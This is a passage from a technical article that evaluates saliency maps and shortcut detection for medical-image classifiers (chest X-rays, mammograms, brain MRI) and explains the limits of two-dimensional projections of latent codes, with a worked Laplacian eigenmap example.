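XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, was the only method that did significantly better than the average picture, which was the same for every patient. The other seven methods did worse than that picture on pneumonia.

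XRAI also failed the randomization test on both collections. Its maps from the fully randomized network still resembled the original maps more than two different patients' maps resembled each other. So the method that localized best produced maps that depended too little on what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both collections but did not localize better than the average picture on either.

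Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random starting weights and compared the maps, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. On pneumothorax, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 for the saliency methods, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained on the outlines. This is weaker evidence against the maps, because two networks can be equally accurate while using different parts of the image, and faithful maps should then differ. Still, a doctor might see a different explanation for the same patient after a routine retraining.

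The CheXlocalize benchmark, which a Stanford team published in 2022, added a comparison with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods, but its average hit rate was 29% lower than the second group's and its average overlap 24% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 66% lower.

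Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Its maps had only 14 by 14 cells, stretched over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. The network recognized tubes, pacemakers and other devices almost perfectly, but the map's peak fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Overlap is less reliable than hit rate for comparing Grad-CAM with radiologists, because radiologists disagree about where a finding ends. Even for an enlarged heart, where they did best, their outlines had an average overlap of only 0.72 with the reference. Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than the radiologists on two findings, but its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs on any finding.

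Researchers still use the benchmark. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses these images to compare Grad-CAM with a chest X-ray network designed to be explainable, and Chapagai and colleagues found hit rates of 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.888 for radiologists.

### Are the maps worse in dense breasts?

Dense breast tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour. If saliency maps were also worse in dense breasts, the explanations would be least reliable for the women whose mammograms are hardest to read.

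Jaheen tested this on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer, from 751 patients in a public collection of digitized films. Radiologists had graded the breast as dense in 632 views and non-dense in 713. Jaheen trained five copies each of three types of convolutional network to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. For every view, at least one copy of each type had been trained without that patient's data. The maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline, and an occlusion method that blurred one 12.5 mm window at a time.

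The peak of the Grad-CAM map hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the difference. Grad-CAM's energy lift was 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts, so the ratio of lesion to background saliency was 45% lower.

Much of this gap is due to the kinds of cancer in the two groups. Calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks) made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in the others. Their lift was 1.81 bits lower than that of masses (solid lumps). The 27-point difference in the share of calcifications would by itself produce a gap of about half a bit (0.27 × 1.81).

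To compare similar lesions, Jaheen used a regression that adjusts for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other factors. Lesion type accounted for 88% of the resulting change in the lift gaps. Negative numbers in the table mean the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Method | Lift gap, unadjusted (bits) | Same adjustment for all methods | Separate adjustment for each method | Hits per 100 lesions, unadjusted | Hits per 100 lesions, adjusted |
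|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 | −12.7 | −6.8 |

Jaheen's main analysis assumed that lesion type and the other factors affect all three methods equally, so it reduced each lift gap by the same amount, about 0.7 bits. This left a significant gap for occlusion (p = 0.04). However, a statistical test favoured adjusting each method separately, and none of the three lift gaps was significant when this was done. The occlusion gap was also concentrated in EfficientNet, one of the three network types, where it was −1.19 bits. The evidence that maps are worse for comparable lesions is therefore weak. The adjusted differences in hits were also not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but they are large enough that a real effect remains possible,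 particularly for masses.

It is also debatable whether to adjust for lesion type at all. If dense tissue hides masses more than it hides calcifications, radiologists will find fewer of the masses, and the high share of calcifications is a result of density. Adjusting for lesion type would then remove part of the effect the audit was meant to measure. Women with dense breasts get worse maps whether or not lesion type is part of the reason. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density can't influence, such as view and breast size, Grad-CAM still had a gap of −0.51 bits (confidence interval −0.90 to −0.12).

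### Is the image, the map or the network responsible?

Jaheen used three controls to look for the source of the unadjusted gaps. One was a map made without a network, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. The lift of this map was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so about half of Grad-CAM's gap could arise because lesions there are less conspicuous. All three saliency methods had larger gaps than this map, but the excess was significant only for occlusion after correction for multiple tests.

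Another control replaced the networks' trained weights with random ones. The gap between dense and other breasts disappeared for both Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, though Jaheen tested Integrated Gradients on one network type. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned and is not built into the saliency methods.

The remaining control, the lesion-reliance test, checks whether a network uses the lesion, and it doesn't need a saliency map. Jaheen erased the lesion and a 5 mm margin by filling them in from the surrounding tissue, ran the network again, and measured how far the score for cancer fell. Erasing any piece of tissue may change the score a little, so Jaheen also erased up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracted their average effect:

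$$\text{reliance} = \text{drop after erasing the lesion} - \text{average drop after erasing other regions}$$

Reliance on the cancer was 0.34 lower in dense breasts, on the log-odds scale of the network's score, and 0.24 lower after adjustment. The networks were also less accurate in dense breasts, ranking a malignant view above a benign one about 76% of the time, compared with 82% in the others. Some of the maps that looked worse may therefore have accurately shown networks relying less on the cancer.

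Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the audit doesn't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely. The views were also all scanned films, so the audit should be repeated on digital mammograms.

### Why a map on the lesion doesn't show that the model uses it

In Arun and colleagues' test, the average picture scored well at localizing pneumonia even though no classifier was involved. A high localization score therefore cannot, by itself, show what a classifier uses. The classifier might use the lesion, or the map might follow visible structures or the disease's usual location.

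Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, directly compared localization with the network's use of the highlighted regions. They trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They then trained a second version with the extra goal that flipping or cropping a slice should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either version.

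| Measure | Standard training | With the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Peak inside the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last three rows measure faithfulness. Insertion reverses the deletion test by starting with a baseline image and restoring the most important pixels first. Localization improved on both measures, while faithfulness improved slightly on one test, worsened slightly on another and stayed the same on the third. These changes in faithfulness were no larger than the typical variation between groups of patients, so the experiment shows no clear gain or loss in faithfulness.

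Earlier researchers had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including anatomy and the choice of slice. Both versions of the network classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the peak of the map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with standard training and 13% with the extra goal. Pituitary tumours grow at the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy may be enough to identify them. Akter and colleagues caution that their results do not show whether the network relied on that anatomy.

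Maps that all mark the lesion can also differ in faithfulness. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared saliency methods on a network that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion. In a malignant example, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion. But across the 116 test scans, the deletion score was 0.34 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for HiResCAM, a closely related method. Removing patches in random order gave 0.51.

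Those scores come from a procedure that excludes the removed patches from the network's calculations. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, all the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.36, and so did random removal. They suspect that the black patches hid the differences between methods by making the scans too unlike the training data. The network was right in only 57% of the test cases, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for a more accurate network.

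### When the map misses the lesion

A saliency map may miss the lesion because it misrepresents a model that uses the lesion, or because it correctly shows that the model uses something else. The CheXlocalize paper points out that a localization score can't distinguish between these cases. A hospital that relied on the score could reject a sound model because of a bad map.

Arun and colleagues give an example in which a low localization score might reflect a fault in the model. A chest tube, which drains the air from a pneumothorax, is strong evidence that the patient has one, but much of the tube may lie outside the outline. If a network detects pneumothorax by recognizing the tube, an accurate map will mark the tube and get a low score. But evidence outside the outline isn't always a shortcut. Radiologists also look at the area around a lesion, and a network may need healthy tissue for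 comparison.

Testing the model on altered images can help to settle the question. Suppose a map doesn't highlight a tumour, but erasing the tumour lowers the model's predicted probability of cancer from 90% to 30%, while erasing similar patches elsewhere changes little. The model then depends on the tumour, and the map fails to show this. If the probability stays at 90%, the model doesn't need the tumour for this prediction. It may still use the tumour alongside other evidence that is enough by itself, so researchers would also have to erase the areas the map highlights, both on their own and together with the tumour.

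For users who only want to know where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained on outlines or boxes. In their tests, these networks localized both diseases significantly better than any saliency method. However, radiologists must first annotate many images to train them, and their output doesn't explain the score of a separate risk model.

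## Can a saliency map expose a shortcut or a wrong prediction?

A saliency map might reveal a fault in the model, such as reliance on a hospital's marker instead of the lungs. Developers can search thousands of maps for such faults before the model reaches patients, and can check what they find by altering images and rerunning the model. A map might also help a doctor spot a wrong prediction, but this is harder because the doctor has only one score and one map, and nobody knows the outcome yet.

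Many of a model's faults come from relying on shortcuts, signals that predict the label in the training data but are not the disease itself. Chest tubes are one example. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) showed that networks did worse at detecting pneumothorax when the researchers left out the X-rays with tubes. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. Testing a model on held-out patients from the same hospital doesn't expose such a shortcut, because the signal predicts the label for them too.

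### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The negative X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 images from one US hospital, and the positive ones from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, which the researchers call worst-case confounding.

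The network did well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the original ones. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. These results were strong evidence of a fault before anyone looked at a saliency map, but they didn't show which signals the network was using.

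To find the shortcuts, the researchers drew maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, here COVID-negative training X-rays. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters labelling the patient's left or right side, or arrows drawn on a published image. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in these areas, but the areas differ between image collections if patients stood differently or the X-rays passed through their bodies in a different direction.

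The researchers then changed the suspicious features and reran the network. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds as much. They also moved the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images, and this raised the log-odds by 6.57.

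They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders, but also the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifier usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the changed features together were enough to change its prediction, but this doesn't show how much of the effect came from shortcuts. The marker swap is better evidence on that point because it changes only the marker.

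The maps were therefore useful mainly for suggesting what to test. If a map highlights the diaphragm, the network could have used the patient's position or disease at the base of the lungs. Researchers can't tell which from the map, but they can often find out by altering the image and running the network again.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at another hospital isn't enough either, because some shortcuts work there too. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and the difference in patient position existed in both datasets. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the network's performance, though they inferred this and didn't measure it directly. Saliency maps could be most valuable for these shortcuts, since the model's accuracy doesn't reveal them.

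Finding shortcuts takes many saliency maps. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," Janizek said in a 2021 article from the Allen School, the researchers' department at the University of Washington. Different types of map can also highlight different features. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, as a doctor might hope. A more detailed gradient map of the same network also highlighted tubes, wires and written annotations. The paper says these may be shortcuts, but it doesn't report altering them to see whether the predictions change.

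### Planted shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected a shortcut when they made their saliency maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps would help someone who did not suspect one. They used X-rays of hands, which show a child's bone age, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In each set, they planted a signal in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

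To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal $c$ to images that the network had not assigned to the signal's class $j$, and measured how often the prediction switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction with } c = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without } c \neq j\big)$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and one with a score below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. The researchers then compared maps from the two kinds of network using a similarity index, where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient).

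| Maps compared, for the hospital tag | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tagged image, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Normal network, tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 |
| The two networks, tagged image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 |
| The two networks, image without a tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 |

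If a network uses a visible tag and the image contains one, the map tends to mark it (top row). But maps of a normal network also partly mark the tag, even though adding a tag rarely changes that network's prediction (second row). A marked tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut until someone removes the tag and reruns the network. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on it, even though the researchers knew it did.

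The bottom row represents an auditor who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault here. By their own rule of thumb, however, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. The conclusion still holds, because the auditor has no normal network for comparison. Even with one, the difference would be hard to interpret, because Arun and colleagues found that retraining from new random starting weights can also change the maps considerably. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, found that explanations often contain a good deal of information about planted signals, but in a form that people often can't see.

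This situation is also harder than many real audits. The COVID-19 shortcuts included side markers and patient positions that appeared in ordinary images, so anyone reviewing maps would have come across them. An auditor would be more likely to miss a signal that is rare, or absent from the hospital being audited.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one group about possible shortcuts. Without an explanation, a classifier that relied on a shortcut got a median rating of 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3, which was still not a rejection, and the difference was significant only in the group without the warning. The median was 2 only among people who had the warning and a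 different kind of explanation, which tests how much a model depends on a concept the user names. That method requires the user to suspect the right concept first.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion with different methods. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays after adding an artificial signal (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction) to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. Using only images in which the signal had changed the prediction, they measured the share of its pixels that were among the 10% most important on the map. SHAP did best of the five methods they applied to a standard network. It found tags extremely well but did poorly on the lines. Guided backpropagation scored similarly whether or not the network relied on the signal.

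The two studies are compatible, since the 2022 team tested only gradient methods on its X-rays. SHAP removes regions and measures the effect, so a tag that the network ignores should get little importance. But Sun and colleagues knew where each signal was and scored the maps by computer. Their result shows that SHAP maps contain the information, but it doesn't show that a person would notice it without already suspecting a shortcut.

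### Shortcuts that a map can't locate

Some shortcuts have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast alone could distinguish positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset. Both are properties of the whole image. A network that used them might produce a map that covers the lungs, because the lungs are as sharp or blurred as the rest of the image.

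In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts by hiding the part of the image that doctors need. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital and measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it (0.5 is chance). Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a box covering the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had used additional information from the visible parts of the image. A radiology resident who viewed similar images, with the lungs covered by a box or cut out along their outline, recognized only 2 of 35 abnormalities.

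A network trained on complete X-rays also did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. This shows that the area around the lungs contained a good deal of the information the network had learned to use. The network may still have used the lungs in complete X-rays, because cutting them out along their outline leaves their shape and the heart visible.

The team drew SHAP maps to identify that information. In some X-rays, the maps marked a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart, a shortcut that a doctor can recognize at once. In X-rays without lungs, they marked areas near the image edge, and nothing visible explained why. Sourget and colleagues also note that a map of one image may miss a pattern of noise that a scanner adds to every image.

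Their experiment with eye photographs shows a different problem. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow at its centre. The disc's size alone is not a sign of the disease. SHAP marked the disc, which seems right, but a map that marks the disc looks the same whether the network uses the disc's size or its hollow. When the researchers enlarged the visible disc area in only one of the two groups, a network trained on discs alone separated healthy from diseased eyes perfectly, so its output depended on size.

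### Searching for shortcuts across many images

Several newer methods analyse a whole dataset instead of inspecting individual maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares maps across a dataset, partly because people can't see every cue. In earlier work, the same team compared the maps of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans with maps for predicting sex or race. The maps aligned, and the team concluded that the disease networks used demographic shortcuts. Alignment shows that the networks draw on the same regions, but they may use different features within those regions, as with the optic disc.

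*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up importance by object type in photographs and detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps with similar spatial patterns, then alters the marked regions to see whether the model's performance changes. This automates the two steps of the COVID-19 study, in which maps suggested a shortcut and altered images tested it.

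Other methods look for shortcuts without using saliency maps. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts, and instead uses an image generator to add one abnormality to a normal chest X-ray. If the predicted probability of a different abnormality also rises, the model may be treating the added one as a sign of the other. *RoentMod* reports such rises in the existing models it tested. Some abnormalities occur together for medical reasons, so a rise suggests a possible shortcut but doesn't prove one.

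*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) trains small classifiers on the output of each stage of a chest X-ray model to see where a prediction forms. When the team compared X-ray machines, predictions of an enlarged heart rose at both early and late stages, a pattern that earlier work had linked to shortcuts spread over the whole image. But X-rays from one of the machines also had an "R" in the corner, so the shortcut may have been local. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches for the internal components responsible for a shortcut. It argues that developers need to know which components these are to repair the model, and that a saliency map can't identify them.

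### Can a map warn that one prediction is wrong?

A doctor who can't alter thousands of images to check one patient's result might instead hope that a wrong prediction comes with an odd-looking map. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea in November 2026 with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides the image into patches and learns how to combine them. They trained both on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on 21,834 X-rays from other patients there, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site.

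Each network predicted whether each X-ray showed each of 12 findings, or 8 at Stanford, where fewer findings were labeled. This gave 303,768 predictions per network. A network flagged a finding if its score was above a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a useful warning could have caught many errors.

To turn the look of a map into a number, the researchers defined anatomical enrichment. Software outlines the chest region, which includes the lungs, the heart and a small margin, and compares its share of the saliency with its share of the image:

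$$E = \frac{\text{saliency inside the chest} \,/\, \text{total saliency}}{\text{chest area} \,/\, \text{image area}}$$

If the chest covers half of the image and receives 80% of the saliency, the enrichment is 1.6. A map that spreads its saliency evenly has an enrichment of 1. Unlike the localization scores for tumours and other lesions, enrichment can be calculated without knowing where the disease is, so a hospital could calculate it for every new patient.

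Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses:

- Maps of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct flags.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

The first was partly true. The convolutional network's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital might learn from a shift that its X-rays differ from the training data, but not whether the predictions have become less reliable.

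To test the second hypothesis, the researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one. They did the same for the margin, a simple measure of confidence equal to the distance between the network's score and its threshold.

| Site | Convolutional, enrichment | Convolutional, margin | Transformer, enrichment | Transformer, margin |
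|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Enrichment was close to the chance level of 0.5 except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. The choice of Grad-CAM doesn't explain these results. With LIME and SHAP, the convolutional network's enrichment was also at or below chance at NIH and above chance in Hanoi. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were almost evenly spread, and its enrichment with LIME and SHAP stayed near chance at all three sites.

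For the third hypothesis, the researchers combined the measures in a single error detector:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 m + \gamma_2 g + \gamma_3 E)$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $g$ is the difference between the network's predictions for the X-ray and for its mirror image, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the weights $\gamma$ on half of the NIH test patients and compared the detector with one that left out $E$. Including enrichment improved the detector by at most 0.0076, on the same scale as the table, across both networks, all sites, and flagged and unflagged findings. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011. For the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector worse by 0.023.

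### Why the relation reversed

The loss in Hanoi occurred because enrichment was related to correctness in opposite ways at the two sites. At NIH, among the convolutional network's flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned a negative weight for enrichment (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were right more often. When the researchers refitted the detector on Hanoi data, the weight became +0.348, but the detector still had no significant advantage over confidence alone.

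Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. In Hanoi, the convolutional network flagged infiltration, a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, on 195 X-rays, but only 58 X-rays had it, so at least 70% of these flags were wrong. Their maps were among the least concentrated, with a median enrichment of 1.33, compared with 1.94 for enlarged hearts. Pooling so many wrong, low-enrichment flags with those for other findings can make enrichment look informative overall, even if it can't separate right from wrong flags for infiltration. When the researchers looked at one finding and site at a time, enrichment separated right from wrong flags better than chance in only 3 of 20 cases for the convolutional network and in none of 23 for the transformer.

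The labels may also contribute. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, and some reports or labels missed real disease. If a model correctly flagged that disease, its prediction would count as wrong even though its map marked the lesion. The labels from Stanford and Hanoi are more reliable because several radiologists agreed on them. A hospital can't know in advance whether concentrated maps will accompany correct or incorrect predictions, so a rule that trusts concentrated maps could lead it to accept more errors.

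### Why a wrong prediction can have a plausible map

A confident false positive needs strong evidence, and for most findings that evidence is in the chest. If a network misclassifies an old lung scar as a tumour, an accurate saliency map marks the scar, because the scar produced the high score. A real tumour in the same place would produce much the same map. The error is in the classification rather than the location, so no map of locations can show it.

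The data fit this explanation. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of flags had a value below 1. Evidence from outside the chest could therefore have dominated only a small share of its errors.

But enrichment is a coarse measure because it treats the whole chest as one region. A map that marks the left lung when the disease is in the right one can still have a high value, though a radiologist might notice the error. Chapagai and colleagues did not test other summaries of the maps or how human readers used them. They suggest that disagreement between saliency methods, which was large in their data, might behave differently from enrichment as a warning sign.

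### Missed findings

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the convolutional network had not flagged, but in the opposite direction. X-rays with a missed finding tended to have more concentrated maps than X-rays without the finding. The missed findings were often near misses, in which the network had detected some evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already contains most of this information because it measures the distance from the threshold.

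When the researchers refitted the detector at each site, they did see gains for missed findings: 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. They added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation. Refitting would also require a hospital to have X-rays with reliable labels, which the researchers recommend using to reset the network's thresholds instead. At the NIH threshold, the convolutional network found only 1 of Stanford's 121 cases of fluid in the lungs, although its scores still ranked X-rays with and without the fluid fairly well (AUC 0.83).

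## What does a two-dimensional projection preserve?

A projection reduces each patient's latent code to two coordinates. The code has 13 numbers in the final heart-motion network and often hundreds in larger models, so the projection has to discard or distort some information, and methods differ in what they discard or distort.

### Why a plane is too small

Three patients can all be equally far apart on a plane, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth patient can't be placed at that same distance from all three, because the four would have to form a pyramid. In a code of ten numbers, up to 11 patients can all be equally far apart.

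Many methods are therefore designed only to keep each patient's nearest neighbours nearby, without preserving most other distances. Even this can be impossible. Suppose 20 patients each differ from a central patient by one unit, up or down, in just one of the ten numbers. All 20 are at distance 1 from the central patient, and any two of them are at least 1.4 apart. On a plane, at most five points can lie within a given distance of a centre while all being farther than that distance from each other. Any plot of these patients must therefore separate some true neighbours or place some patients who are not neighbours close together.

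In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove a general version of this. They treat the data as a graph with neighbouring points linked, and show that for nearly all possible graphs the number of dimensions needed to preserve neighbourhoods grows with the logarithm of the number of points. They conclude that two- and three-dimensional plots are "doomed to misrepresent" some neighbourhoods.

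That conclusion is too strong for a small clinical dataset. With 302 patients, their formula gives a minimum of about one dimension, which doesn't rule out a plane. They also cite an older theorem that most graphs of this size need at least 20 dimensions in ordinary Euclidean space. But if two patients count as neighbours when they are within a fixed distance of each other, 13-number codes can never form a graph that needs 20 dimensions, so we can infer little about these patients from a result about most graphs. Some data, such as a chain of patients running from mild to severe disease, are easy to represent in two dimensions. How much a plot loses depends on the data and has to be measured.

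### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) draws the shadow that the cloud of codes casts on a flat sheet, and chooses the angle of the sheet so that the shadow loses as little as possible. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the code of patient $i$ after subtracting the average code, and the two columns of $\mathbf{T}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, PCA solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{T}}\; \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{T}\mathbf{T}^\top\mathbf{z}_i \rVert^2$$

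The same two directions also capture the most variance.

A PCA plot can shorten the distances between latent codes but never lengthen them. If two dots are far apart on the plot, their codes are at least that far apart, and an empty gap between two groups of dots means there is also a gap between their codes. However, two dots that overlap may belong to very different patients.

The share of variance captured by the two components indicates how much the plot leaves out. If ten numbers vary equally and independently, the plot shows 20% of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, reports 49% for a set of mouse brain cells but only 6% for the genomes of 3,450 people. In the genome plot, some populations overlapped and separated only along the third component.

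All four methods have a further problem when applied to a risk model, because they start from distances between codes, and these distances don't depend on the weights that turn a code into a score. A number in the code that varies a lot between patients can dominate the plot even if the model gives it almost no weight.

### Laplacian eigenmaps

Belkin and Niyogi (2003), in *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation*, introduced the method behind the heart-motion plot. It uses only the distances between neighbours:

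1. Build a neighbour graph by linking two patients if either is among the other's $k$ nearest in the latent space.
2. Give each link a weight $W_{ij}$. The weight can be 1 for every link, or $e^{-\lVert \mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\rVert^2/t}$, which is smaller for more distant pairs. Pairs without a link get 0.
3. Add up each patient's weights, put the totals on the diagonal of a matrix $\mathbf{D}$, and let $\mathbf{L} = \mathbf{D} - \mathbf{W}$. Solve $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{f} = \lambda\mathbf{D}\mathbf{f}$. Each solution $\mathbf{f}$ is a list with one number per patient.
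4. Sort the solutions by $\lambda$. Drop the first, which has $\lambda = 0$ and gives every patient the same number. Use the next two as the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

The equation comes from a simple aim, which is to keep linked patients close together. For any list of coordinates,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{\text{links}} W_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2}{\sum_i D_{ii} f_i^2}$$

is small if linked patients have similar values. The denominator prevents the method from shrinking the whole plot to a point. Putting everybody in the same place would also make $\lambda$ zero, which is why step 4 drops the constant solution.

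### Four patients in a chain

Suppose patients A, B, C and D form a chain, with A the healthiest and D the sickest. Each is linked only to the next, and all weights are 1. Then

$$\mathbf{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{D} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

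and the first two solutions after the constant one are:

| Patient | First coordinate ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Second coordinate ($\lambda = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

The equation holds for patient B's first coordinate, since the left side is $-1 + 2(0.5) - (-0.5) = 0.5$ and the right side is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

The first coordinate puts the patients in the right order. The second adds no information, because it always equals twice the square of the first, minus 1. The method only requires the two coordinates to be uncorrelated, and a curve that falls and then rises satisfies that. The four dots therefore form an arch (upside down here, but the sign of a coordinate is arbitrary).

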